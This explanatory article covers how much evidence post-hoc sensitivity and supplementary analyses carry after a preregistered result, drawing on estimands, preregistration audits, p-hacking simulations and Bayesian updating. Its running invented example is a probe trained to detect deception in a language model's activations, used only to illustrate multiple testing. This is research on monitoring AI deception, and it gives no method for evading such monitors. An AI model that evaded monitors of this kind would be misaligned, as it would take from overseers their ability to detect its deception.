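# Post-hoc sensitivity analyses after a preregistered result: how much evidence they carry

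## What preregistration, endpoints and sensitivity analyses are

Preregistration means recording what a study will measure, and how its authors will judge the result, before they see the data. The record is dated and usually sits in a public registry, so readers can compare the plan with the published paper. Drug researchers have long done this, and researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning have since adopted the practice. A post-hoc analysis is one that the authors chose after seeing outcome data that could have influenced the choice. Many papers report both a preregistered result and a post-hoc analysis, which is often labelled a "sensitivity analysis" and sometimes looks much better than the preregistered result. Statisticians and philosophers of science disagree about how far a reader should believe the post-hoc analysis, and following their disagreement requires a few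 terms.

### Endpoints and estimands

A study's endpoint is the quantity researchers measure to test their hypothesis, together with the rule for deciding whether the result supports it. For example, the endpoint of a drug trial might be the change in blood pressure after six months, with the drug counted as effective if it beats placebo at a stated level of statistical significance. Trial statisticians often use the word more narrowly. *Principles and recommendations for incorporating estimands into clinical study protocol templates* (Lynggaard, Bell and colleagues, 2022) uses it only for the variable that investigators measure in each participant. For preregistration, the rule matters as much as the variable, because researchers who specify only the variable can still decide afterwards what counts as success.

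An endpoint is frozen if the researchers fixed it in a dated record before they had seen the outcome data it applies to, even if those data already existed. An amendment is a dated change to that record. A deviation is any difference between the record and what the researchers did, whether or not they documented it as an amendment.

The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Statisticians have long used the term, and drug regulators have made it central to how they read trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, finished an addendum on estimands in 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

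An imaginary trial shows why a separate word is necessary. The ICH's (2021) training slides for the addendum describe a trial that compares "Drug X" with placebo in people with uncontrolled hypertension, using the change in systolic blood pressure after six months. Some patients will stop taking Drug X, and some will need another blood-pressure medicine on top of it. The investigators must decide whether to count the patients who stopped. For patients who took a second medicine, they must decide whether to use the actual reading or the one the patient would have had without that medicine. Each answer gives a different number, and any of them could be called "the effect of Drug X".

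The slides describe two estimands. The first is the difference between the groups in mean change in blood pressure, whether or not patients kept taking their assigned treatment, and as if no extra medicine had been available. The second is the difference between the groups in the proportion of successes, where a patient counts as a success only if their blood pressure fell by a clinically meaningful amount without extra medicine. Drug X could do well on one estimand and badly on the other in the same patients.

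Lynggaard and colleagues divide an estimand into five parts: the treatments being compared, the population, the endpoint in their narrow sense, how the study handles events such as stopping treatment or adding a medicine, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in means. The parts have other names outside medicine, but the question of exactly what a number is meant to estimate still applies.

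### P-values, error rates and two kinds of research

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. People often misread it as the probability that there is no effect. Many fields count a p-value below 0.05 as a positive result, but that threshold is only a convention.

A testing procedure's false-positive rate is the probability that it indicates an effect when there is none. Its power is the probability that it indicates an effect when an effect of a stated size exists. Power depends heavily on the amount of data, so a negative result from a small study may be very weak evidence against an effect.

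Both quantities are properties of the whole procedure, including any choice between analyses, rather than of a single line of statistical output. Researchers who run one test at the 0.05 threshold, and report it whatever the result, have a false-positive rate of 5% if the test's assumptions hold. If they would have tried another analysis after a disappointing result, they are following a different procedure with a different rate, even if the output in their paper is identical. Readers often cannot tell from the paper alone which procedure the researchers followed, and a preregistration supplies part of that missing information.

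This is why researchers distinguish confirmatory research, which tests a claim by a rule fixed in advance, from exploratory research, which searches data for claims worth testing. Science needs both, and most hypotheses come from exploration, but it is misleading to present one as the other. Suppose Drug X shows no benefit overall, but the authors then notice a benefit among women over 60 and open their paper with a theory of why the drug should help older women in particular. This is HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), which means presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come before them. Authors who report the same finding but say they came across it while looking through the data have not HARKed.

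### Sensitivity analysis and supplementary analysis

The addendum defines "sensitivity analysis" more narrowly than everyday scientific usage, where the term can mean almost any second look at the data. Under its definition, a sensitivity analysis keeps the estimand of the main analysis and changes the assumptions behind the estimate, to test whether the conclusion holds. A supplementary analysis helps people understand the treatment effect in some other way. The FDA edition gives supplementary analyses lower priority and calls for investigators to plan their sensitivity analyses in advance. It also recommends changing assumptions in a structured way, because if several change at once and the result changes, nobody can tell which assumption was responsible.

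Drug X supplies an example of each. The estimand that supposes no extra medicine was available requires the blood pressure that patients who took some would have had without it. Nobody observed this, so the statisticians fill in values from a model, which may be wrong. The ICH slides therefore propose a tipping-point analysis, which repeats the calculation with filled-in values less and less favourable to the drug until the benefit disappears. The result is robust if this happens only under assumptions that no clinician would accept, but depends heavily on the model if a small change is enough. This analysis still addresses the original question. The slides' example of a supplementary analysis addresses a different but useful question by comparing how many patients in each group needed extra medicine, and how soon. Fewer patients on Drug X might need a second medicine even if the main analysis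 found no difference in blood pressure, and the main finding would still stand.

The line between sensitivity and supplementary analyses has never been entirely clear. A draft of the addendum allowed a supplementary analysis to address either the same estimand or a different one, but the final text dropped that sentence without replacing it with a rule. Lynggaard and colleagues propose that any other way of estimating the same estimand is a sensitivity analysis, and any estimate of a different estimand is supplementary. In the ICH slides, however, a change of statistical method can also be a supplementary analysis. In December 2025, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, found that trialists were still using three incompatible readings of "supplementary" and asked the ICH to settle the matter.

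Lynggaard and colleagues' rule is the most useful one for judging later analyses because it makes the reader ask whether an analysis addresses the preregistered question. It is also stricter than common practice. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* lists a change in the definition of the outcome, such as a new cut-off point, as an example of a sensitivity analysis. Under the stricter rule, a new cut-off changes the endpoint and therefore the estimand, so the analysis is supplementary. Subgroups are harder to classify. Lynggaard and colleagues accept routine subgroup tables as sensitivity analyses because the tables check the assumption that the effect is similar in all patients. But a claim that the drug works in women over 60 changes the population, and therefore the estimand, even if it uses the same numbers.

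An analysis can keep the same estimand and still not be a useful check. In *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials*, Morris, Kahan and White (2014) ask whether a proposed analysis addresses the same question as the primary one, whether it could give a different result, and whether, if the results did differ, there would be any doubt about which to believe. The analysis is useful only if the answer to all three questions is yes. *Estimation of treatment effects in short‐term depression studies* contains an example of a re-analysis that looks like a check but isn't one. Many patients leave depression trials before the end, and two quite different statistical models can make the same assumption about those patients. Agreement between the models is then not evidence that the assumption is true.

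### When the authors chose the analysis

The definitions so far concern what an analysis is for. Separately, its authors can choose it at one of three times.

The authors may choose an analysis before the data exist. No outcome can then have influenced them, because there were no outcomes.

Researchers may also choose the endpoint after the data exist but before anyone on the team has seen the outcomes. In a blinded trial, the statisticians can know how many patients dropped out, and how widely the blood-pressure readings vary overall, without knowing who received the drug. If more patients drop out than expected, the team can still decide how to deal with them, and it cannot easily bias that decision in favour of the drug. A machine-learning team is in a similar position if it has a test set but has not yet scored its system on it. An endpoint fixed at this stage still counts as frozen,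 although the reader has to trust that nobody on the team had seen the outcomes.

They may also choose the analysis after seeing the outcomes, which makes it post hoc. The FDA edition says trial reports should state at which of these points each main, sensitivity and supplementary analysis was chosen.

"Sensitivity analysis" thus refers to an analysis's purpose and "post-hoc" to its timing. An analysis can be either, both or neither, as the Drug X trial illustrates.

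| | Authors chose it before seeing outcomes | Authors chose it after seeing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity analysis** (same estimand, other assumptions) | The protocol announces a tipping-point analysis | A journal's reviewer doubts the filled-in values, and the authors add a tipping-point analysis |
| **Supplementary analysis** (another question) | The protocol announces a comparison of how many patients needed extra medicine | The main result is negative, and the authors find a benefit in women over 60 |

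The two right-hand cases are both post hoc, but few readers would give them the same weight. Late choices can also come from regulators, not only from authors seeking a better result. Fletcher and colleagues report complaints from drug companies that regulators agreed to an estimand in the protocol, then asked for a different one during their review and gave it priority in their decision.

### An invented study

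A made-up study from AI research illustrates these terms. A team wants to know whether it can detect deception in a language model from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. To do this, the team uses a probe, a simple classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, trained on activations to detect some property. The team collects transcripts of honest and deceptive answers, labels them, and trains the probe to give the deceptive ones higher scores. It then uses the probe to score a separate set of transcripts held out of training.

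The team measures success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. An AUROC of 1 means that every deceptive answer scores above every honest one, while 0.5 means that the probe does no better than chance.

Before scoring the held-out transcripts, the team specifies one test in a dated record. The test uses one probe, on one layer of the model, and one set of transcripts. The team will claim that the probe detects deception if its AUROC on that set is above 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. When the team runs the test, the p-value is above 0.05, so the test fails. The probe may still be useful, because with few transcripts the test may have had little power.

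The team then tries 20 variants on the same transcripts, each with the same 0.05 threshold, and one passes. All 20 are post hoc, but only some are sensitivity analyses. A variant that recalculates the p-value to allow for several transcripts having come from one conversation is a sensitivity analysis because it keeps the estimand. A variant that reads a different layer tests a different probe, so it is supplementary, even if the team calls it a sensitivity analysis. Leaving out the transcripts whose labels people disagreed about could be classified either way, because it might repair bad data or might restrict the claim to easy cases without the team saying so.

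Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, run similar tests. If the team wrote its paper as though it had expected the passing variant to work all along, that would be HARKing. Even if the team reports the failed preregistered test, all 20 variants and the single pass, the reader still has to decide how much evidence the pass provides. That depends on how often a probe that detects nothing would pass at least once in 20 attempts, which variant passed, and why the team tried it.

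## What a frozen endpoint fixes, and how firmly

The plan in the invented probe study leaves several decisions for after the scores are in. The team must still decide whether to drop transcripts that break off halfway, whether to count two answers from one conversation as one observation or two, and which statistical test to use for the p-value. Any of these decisions can move a result across the threshold.

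### What the plan has to settle

A plan that leaves no such room covers:

- the data: which cases, how many, and when collection stops
- exclusions, including what happens to missing or unreadable answers
- the measure, how to compute it, and what counts as one observation
- the statistical test and its threshold
- the decision rule, meaning what the authors will conclude from each possible pattern of results
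- the code that turns raw data into the reported number

A whole result can depend on the rule for handling unreadable answers. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a case involving a harness, which is everything around a language model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the length limits and the parser that extracts an answer from the model's text. An automated search had found a harness that seemed to fix the poor performance of a small model tuned on longevity research. Later audits found that the starting configuration had given no readable answer on any of the 556 rows of a corrected re-evaluation, and that the gain came from rows the starting configuration had left unreadable. The new harness scores much higher if unreadable answers count as wrong, but if the analyst drops them, the starting configuration has no answers left to compare.

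The audits also found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation. Freezing code doesn't protect against this kind of error, because it preserves any faults already there. A replication that used the same software did not detect the error.

The decision rule and the unit of observation matter too. In *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, Xiao (2026) tested how a false description of a part affects a model that completes computer-aided design programs. The frozen rule required a significant result in at least two of three training runs. Xiao tested two description formats in each run, which gave six comparisons. All six were significant when Xiao counted 400 programs, and five were significant when Xiao counted the 298 distinct inputs those programs gave the model. The result met the rule either way, but if it had been closer,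 the choice of unit would have determined whether it did.

### What each kind of record proves

Some ways of recording a plan prove much less than others. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) required a plan to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify as the right document, and stored with a third party.

Machine-learning papers often give a hash instead, or as well. A hash is a short string that a standard procedure, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the file a reader downloads has the hash that the authors recorded, it is the same file. But the hash contains no date, and authors who first print it in their paper could have written the plan just before publication. Readers can tell when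 the file existed only if someone independent received the hash at a known time.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a public registry | The plan existed in this wording on the registry's date | Whether the authors had seen outcomes by then |
| Hash lodged with a third party | The file existed in this form by that date | Whether the authors had seen outcomes, and whether they lodged hashes of other plans |
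| Hash printed only in the paper | The file is the one the authors hashed | When they wrote it |
| Commit in a public repository | The wording, and the order of changes as the repository now shows it | The date, unless the host or an outsider recorded when the commit appeared |
| Commit in a private repository | Nothing that an outsider can check until the authors open it | The date, and whether the authors edited the history first |

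A commit is a saved version of a set of files in a system such as Git, which programmers use to track changes. Git users can rewrite a project's history, and the date on a commit comes from the user's own computer, where the user can set it by hand. Goos, in *Multi-Stage Registration*, therefore makes too strong a claim in recommending Git for research plans because updates are permanent and carry a timestamp. A copy that someone else downloaded at the time is better evidence of when a plan was written than the date on the commit.

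A reader needs to know both the date of a registry entry and what the authors knew on that date. In *The N250 event-related potential as an index of face familiarity*, a replication study of brain responses to faces, the authors disclose that they posted their plan to the registry after analysing the data. The journal had accepted the article without seeing the results, which safeguards against selective publication, but the registry entry adds no further protection.

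### Degrees of prospectiveness

"Prospective" therefore covers a range of situations. On the registration form for the Open Science Framework (OSF), a widely used registry run by the Center for Open Science, authors state how much they already know about their data. The first option is that the data do not yet exist, and the second is that the data exist but the authors cannot yet observe them. This prior knowledge can vary within one paper. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* reports four experiments. The researchers registered no plan for the first. They registered the plan for one of the others before collecting data, and the plans for the remaining two after collecting the data but before analysing them. By then, they had already used the data from those two to set exclusion rules, with the experimental conditions hidden.

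Xu and Chen ran four preregistered studies of harnesses, and they knew more each time they wrote a plan. They froze each plan before running any model on the questions reserved for that study's replication and test, so no outcome on those questions could have influenced it. They froze the first plan on 30 September 2026. A week later, after seeing the first study's results, they froze a second plan to test the same hypotheses on a larger model. Harness search raised that model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, to about 0.54, roughly the score from giving the best constant answer to every question. That comparison was not a confirmatory endpoint, so Xu and Chen reported it as descriptive. On 26 October they froze a third plan that made it a hypothesis to be tested with other models and benchmarks. On one benchmark, FPB, the harnesses beat the constant answer.

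Knowing the earlier results did not undermine the third study, because researchers used those results to form a question and then tested it on new data, as exploratory work is supposed to be followed up. But the four studies do not count as four independent predictions.

The plan for the fourth study was also on the OSF, but Xu and Chen labelled everything in that study descriptive rather than confirmatory. They did so because they had failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication call and had recorded the deviation after they knew the results.

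If one arm of a comparison already has scores when the rules are frozen, the freeze fully protects the other arm but only partly protects the contrast between them. Xiao's CAD study tested whether a wrong description harms a standard model more than a control model, which was trained on programs paired with other programs' descriptions so that it could not learn what the descriptions meant. Xiao fixed and hashed the rules for this comparison while the control had no data on the 400 programs, and argues that the difference was unknowable at that point. The exact difference was unknowable, but the standard model's scores already gave partial information about it. If the standard model's score has dropped sharply, the difference will favour the hypothesis unless the control's score drops about as much, so someone who expects the control's score to change little can choose a rule with some confidence.

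Before looking at any effect, Xiao also checked statistical power with a script, having first confirmed from the script's structure that it could not compute a mean, a direction or a p-value. Other teams could take the same precaution.

A frozen endpoint is even firmer when the thing under test does not yet exist. Xu and Chen cite Thomas and colleagues, who confirmed their finding on the first eligible language model released after they wrote their plan. Xu and Chen call this a stronger standard than their own, because their freeze fixed the rules but did not rule out tuning to particular models.

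### How a freeze leaks

A plan registered before anyone has seen the data can still leave its authors free to make choices afterward, most often because it is vague. Claesen and colleagues collected 38 plans for articles that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, and had to exclude 11. They could not confidently identify the final plan in four of these cases. The other seven plans lacked basic details, and six of them described no statistical analysis. One of the plans they kept named a regression model and its possible predictors but didn't say which predictors the model would include, so it was compatible with many models besides the published one.

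Some vagueness in preregistrations is innocent, because researchers cannot specify a choice they don't know they are making. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a study by Van Drimmelen and colleagues, who watched medical researchers carry out a preregistered trial in the Netherlands and found that they made some decisions without noticing the alternatives.

Unreported pilots are harder to detect. Suppose the probe team had tried its probe on some of the held-out transcripts the week before it wrote the plan, and had picked the layer that worked. The record would be genuine, but the choice would still be post hoc and would affect error rates in the same way as any other choice made after seeing the data. A pilot on separate transcripts doesn't have this effect, provided the paper reports it. Xu and Chen kept an exposure log, a running list of what they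 had seen and when, which at least commits authors to a specific account.

A team could also register several plans, one for each layer, and cite only the one that succeeded. Every plan would be authentic. A reader can search a public registry for the others, but cannot find hashes the team never mentioned.

Maziarz's argument is more unsettling because it applies even to a perfect plan. Journals reward results that differ from published ones, and results in many fields depend on small choices of design and analysis. He cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-imaging experiment. Experienced researchers have a sense of which choices produce which results, so they can preregister the version most likely to give them a publishable finding, follow it exactly, and report it honestly. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", and the competition that drives it a "novelty game". One of his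 examples is the choice of placebo. Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients can guess they have received the drug. A sponsor who compares such a drug with a sugar pill can expect a larger effect than one who uses a placebo that also dries the mouth.

Maziarz accepts that a full and faithfully followed plan keeps an individual study's false-positive rate where it should be. He objects that many such studies will contradict each other across the literature as a whole. Some of his examples are weaker than they look. He mentions sponsors who enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, but such a trial can give a true answer about those patients. Reading it as an answer about everyone confuses two estimands. He also offers little direct evidence of how often researchers pre-hack on purpose. Still, he is right that readers cannot tell from a registration date how confident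 the authors already were, and a prediction the authors had good reason to think safe is a weaker test of their theory.

### How often researchers follow their plans

Claesen and colleagues compared the 27 usable plans with the published studies on six items: the hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusions, procedure and analysis. Two raters worked independently, settled their disagreements, and then sent their findings to the original authors for comment. Two studies had no deviations, and one had only deviations that its authors fully disclosed. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and exclusions (12 studies).

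These figures include trivial changes as well as serious ones. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children but tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. The raters were also lenient, recording no deviation whenever there was reasonable doubt. This makes vague plans easier to follow, so a high adherence rate could simply mean that the plans were vague.

Later audits give a similar picture. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, 28% of those checked, either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure. *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, examined research on electrical activity in the brain, where analysis involves many choices. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, they found 385 registered studies, of which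 92 had so far led to published papers, and scored each paper on eight criteria. Only 15 of the 92 adhered fully to their registrations, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and he does not suspect fraud. But he adds that nobody really knows how much many of those changes matter.

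Medicine has had registries for longer and has laws to back them. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to declare any change. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the published outcomes with the protocol, or with the registry entry if no protocol from before the trial was available. They counted a declared change as correct reporting, so the study measured only undeclared changes.

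The papers correctly reported 76% of the trials' 97 primary outcomes, the ones on which investigators mainly judge a treatment, and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of these letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and the *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

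Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any particular switch had misled readers, but they summarise an earlier systematic review that gives some indication. Eight of its studies looked at whether switching favoured statistically significant results, and found that it did in half the trials. The reviewers thought this an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes the investigators had measured.

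### The Protzko retraction

Even advocates of preregistration can misdescribe what they registered. In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues, several of them prominent reformers. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and repeated one another's experiments, using large samples and preregistered tests. They reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded, and attributed this success to those practices. The paper also stated that the overall project was preregistered.

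Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer challenged that statement, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In their notice, the editors said that the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, and had selected some of them with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly stated that the whole project was preregistered, but they rejected the journal's other concerns.

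Preregistering each experiment fixes how to judge that experiment, but not how to combine the experiments into a replication rate or whether that rate will be the main result. In a paper that pools many studies, the pooled number is a separate endpoint and needs its own entry in the preregistered plan.

### Registering in stages

Researchers who expect surprises might do better to plan for them. Goos proposes multi-stage registration: researchers register a plan at the outset, update it before each later stage, such as cleaning the data or testing the hypothesis, and publicly log every departure as each stage ends. An analysis counts as confirmatory only if the researchers could not have reliably predicted its outcome from what they knew when they registered its final version.

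Goos illustrates this with a researcher who plans for 100 participants, recruits 40 more and removes four, all before testing anything. Under ordinary preregistration, readers have only his word that he made these changes before seeing results. With a staged record, they can check the order if the dates are trustworthy. If he then adds another comparison because the main test was significant, that comparison is exploratory, as it would be under any system.

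Goos acknowledges that the scheme does nothing to stop people lying about what they have seen, and that there is little or no evidence yet on whether it works. Whether the outcome was predictable is also a matter of judgment. But the scheme would supply the timing of each deviation, which most of the papers in these audits did not report.

### Whether preregistered studies find fewer positive results

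If preregistration stops researchers from selecting flattering analyses, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) tested this by matching each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with a non-preregistered study from the same year with overlapping references. The average share of positive results was 0.69 in the preregistered studies and 0.68 in the others. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but not significantly so. But the preregistered studies more often justified their sample size with a power calculation (55% against 23%), and their median sample was larger (216 people against 116).

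The team departed from its plan by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect, and it reported the result both ways. The p-value was 0.96 with the change and 0.98 without it, so readers can see that the deviation made no difference.

The finding is weaker evidence against preregistration than it first appears. With the other studies at 0.68, the 99% confidence interval allows a share among preregistered studies from about 0.55 to 0.79, so a fall of ten percentage points would fit the data. The researchers counted results differently in the two groups, taking one per registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies and nearly every reported test in the others. Larger samples could also have raised the number of true positives, though adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

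Other comparisons do show a drop. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reports at least one significant effect in 81% of 26 preregistered studies and 97% of 489 others, although researchers who choose to preregister may differ in other ways. The largest gap that van den Akker and colleagues cite comes from Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the outcome. This removes the effect of the journal's preference for positive results as well as the authors' freedom to choose, so the frozen plan cannot explain all of the difference.

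## How choosing after the data weakens the evidence

The audits measure how often researchers depart from their plans, but not how much each departure weakens the evidence. In the hypothetical probe study, the preregistered test failed and one of 20 later variants passed. To judge that pass, a reader first needs to know how often a probe that detects nothing would produce one.

### The best of several tests

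Suppose the probe is useless, so that its true AUROC is 0.5. A single test passes by luck with a probability of α, the significance threshold, which is 0.05 here. It fails with a probability of 1 − α, or 0.95. If the team runs k tests, and luck in one has no bearing on luck in another, the probability that they all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − α)^k. The probability that at least one passes is therefore:

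1 − (1 − α)^k

At a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.23 for five independent tests and 0.64 for 20, so a team that tries 20 independent variants of a useless probe will probably find one that passes.

Stopping at the first significant result doesn't lower the false-positive rate. In *Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways to turn a non-significant result into a significant one (p-hacking), Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) point out that the rate depends on how many tests the researchers would have been willing to run. A team that gets a significant result on its second variant, but would have gone on to the twentieth, has the same false-positive rate of 0.64 as a team that runs all 20 and reports the best.

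The formula assumes independent tests, but variants scored on the same transcripts are almost never independent. In the extreme case, 20 copies of one test pass or fail together, and the false-positive rate stays at 0.05. Most real variants fall between independent and identical. If the errors of 20 variants have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, at least one variant of a useless probe passes about 19% of the time. Four independent tests would give roughly the same rate, so the effective number of tests is about four. Readers can seldom calculate this number exactly, because authors rarely report how strongly their variants' results correlate.

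### How much common choices matter

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, demonstrated the problem with an experiment. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then asked for their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The data were real and the statistical test was standard. The absurd result came from the researchers' freedom to choose how to collect and analyse the data.

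To measure what such freedom does, they generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no effect in them, starting from 20 observations per group, and analysed each sample in several ways. The table shows how often at least one analysis gave a p-value below 0.05. The last column converts each rate into an effective number of tests, using the formula above.

| Choices left open | False-positive rate | Effective number of tests |
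|---|---|---|
| A. Two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| B. Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| C. Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| D. Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% | 18 |

In the first row, the researchers ran three tests, but because the two measures were correlated and the third was their average, the false-positive rate was about that of two independent tests. No single choice is equivalent to more than 2.6 tests, but researchers can combine choices, so the numbers roughly multiply, as the lower rows show. The product of the four is about 19, close to the 18 that the simulation implies. A stricter threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. With all four choices open, 21.5% of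 the samples gave a p-value below 0.01.

Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated 12 strategies, again with no true effect. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave false positives about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts, and correlated outcomes gave fewer. Trying 12 methods of excluding outliers raised the rate to almost 30%. Switching between standard tests of the same difference raised it only to about 7.5%. Testing the whole sample and each of two subgroups, such as men and women, raised it to slightly above 10%.

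Two of their findings are counterintuitive. Large samples rarely protected against p-hacking. A bigger sample makes each estimate more precise, but the estimated effect needed for significance shrinks in proportion, so a useless treatment is just as likely to appear significant. Strategies tried one after another also added less and less. Excluding outliers added ten percentage points on its own but only 3.5 at the end of a series, because earlier strategies had already made many of the same samples significant.

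These rates describe what happens when there is no effect and the researchers are willing to use every option, so they don't estimate how many published findings are false. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched the text of published papers and concluded that p-hacking was widespread, but that its effect was probably weak compared with the real effects under study. They therefore doubted that it had drastically altered the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool many studies. This is somewhat reassuring about whole literatures, but much less so about a single study whose only positive result came from searching through different analyses.

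### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choosing an analysis after seeing the data can weaken the evidence even when researchers run only one. They distinguish fishing, which is running many tests and reporting the best, from something they think is more common. Researchers look at their data, then choose and run a single sensible analysis, but different data would have led them to a different analysis that seemed just as sensible. Such researchers can truthfully say that they did not fish, even though they had not fixed their test in advance.

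Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an imaginary study of whether Democrats do better at a maths problem when it is about health care, and Republicans when it is about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only in men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only in women by saying that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to divide a seven-point scale of party identification into two parties, and what to do with independents. The same theory therefore allows many tests, and a researcher who looks at the data first may see which of them are likely to succeed.

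They argue that a p-value depends on all the data that might have turned up if there were no effect, so the calculation should include what the researchers would have done with other data. Suppose the probe team had plotted the scores from 20 layers, seen that one layer best separated the honest answers from the deceptive ones, and tested only that layer. The team would have run one test, but its false-positive rate would have been about the same as if it had tested all 20 layers and reported the best result.

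Even a specific hypothesis written down in advance can leave a researcher free to decide, after seeing the data, which results support it. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could guess the future position of erotic pictures on a screen more often than chance allows. When critics objected that he could have tested many other patterns, he and two colleagues replied that his hypothesis had been specific and based on earlier research. Gelman and Loken do not doubt his account of his motives, but they answer that his theory would also have fit other results. If students had done significantly worse than chance with the erotic pictures, he could have said that arousal had interfered with their precognition.

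Even an informal look at the data can involve many comparisons. In a comment on Gelman's post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a reader describes a trial of three doses in men and women. The researchers notice that women on the high dose did much better than men on the low dose, and test that difference. Three doses and two sexes make six groups, so the researchers had in effect compared 15 pairs of groups by eye before testing one.

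The argument's weakness is that nobody can observe what researchers would have done with other data, so nobody can say exactly how large the correction should be. Critics can also imagine alternative analyses that the researchers would never have considered. Gelman and Loken give no number, but they say the problem matters much less when effects are large and measurements are precise. If the probe's AUROC were 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03, it would be ten standard errors above chance. No realistic search would produce that result by luck, though a software fault could.

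### Why the winner looks too good

Searching also exaggerates the size of the effect. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and picking the highest estimate tends to pick a large positive error. If the team makes 20 independent estimates with normally distributed errors and the same standard error, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth. With a standard error of 0.03, the highest AUROC among 20 useless probes averages about 0.556. The highest of five averages about 0.535, and the highest of 100 about 0.575. The exaggeration is smaller when the analyses overlap. If the errors of the 20 estimates correlate at 0.8, the highest averages about 0.525.

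Authors can exaggerate an effect without searching if they report it only when it is significant. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.53, slightly above chance. With the same standard error, it needs to score about 0.549 to pass a one-sided test for performance above chance. It passes about a quarter of the time, and its passing scores average about 0.57. Readers who saw only those scores would think the probe's advantage over chance was more than twice its true size.

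More data reduces the exaggeration but not the false-positive rate. Four times as many independent transcripts would halve both the standard error and the exaggeration, so the best of 20 useless probes would average about 0.528. Stefan and Schönbrodt also found in simulations that p-hacking inflated effect sizes most in small samples. In a very large study, a reader may be able to see that the selected effect is too small to matter, even if it is significant.

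### What the invented study should make a reader believe

How strongly a reader should believe a hypothesis after a test depends on the false-positive rate, how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and how often the test would pass if the hypothesis were true (the test's power). Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.20 that the probe detects deception, and the frozen test has a power of 0.80. With a standard error of 0.03, a one-sided test has that power if the true AUROC is about 0.575.

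Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so the reader starts at 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A pass on the frozen test has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, which raises the odds to 4 and the probability to 0.80.

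For the later search, the reader can calculate the probability that at least one variant would pass if the hypothesis were false. The probability that at least one would pass if the hypothesis were true is harder to know, but it cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the first probability.

| Finding | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
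|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen test passes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 |
| The frozen test fails | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
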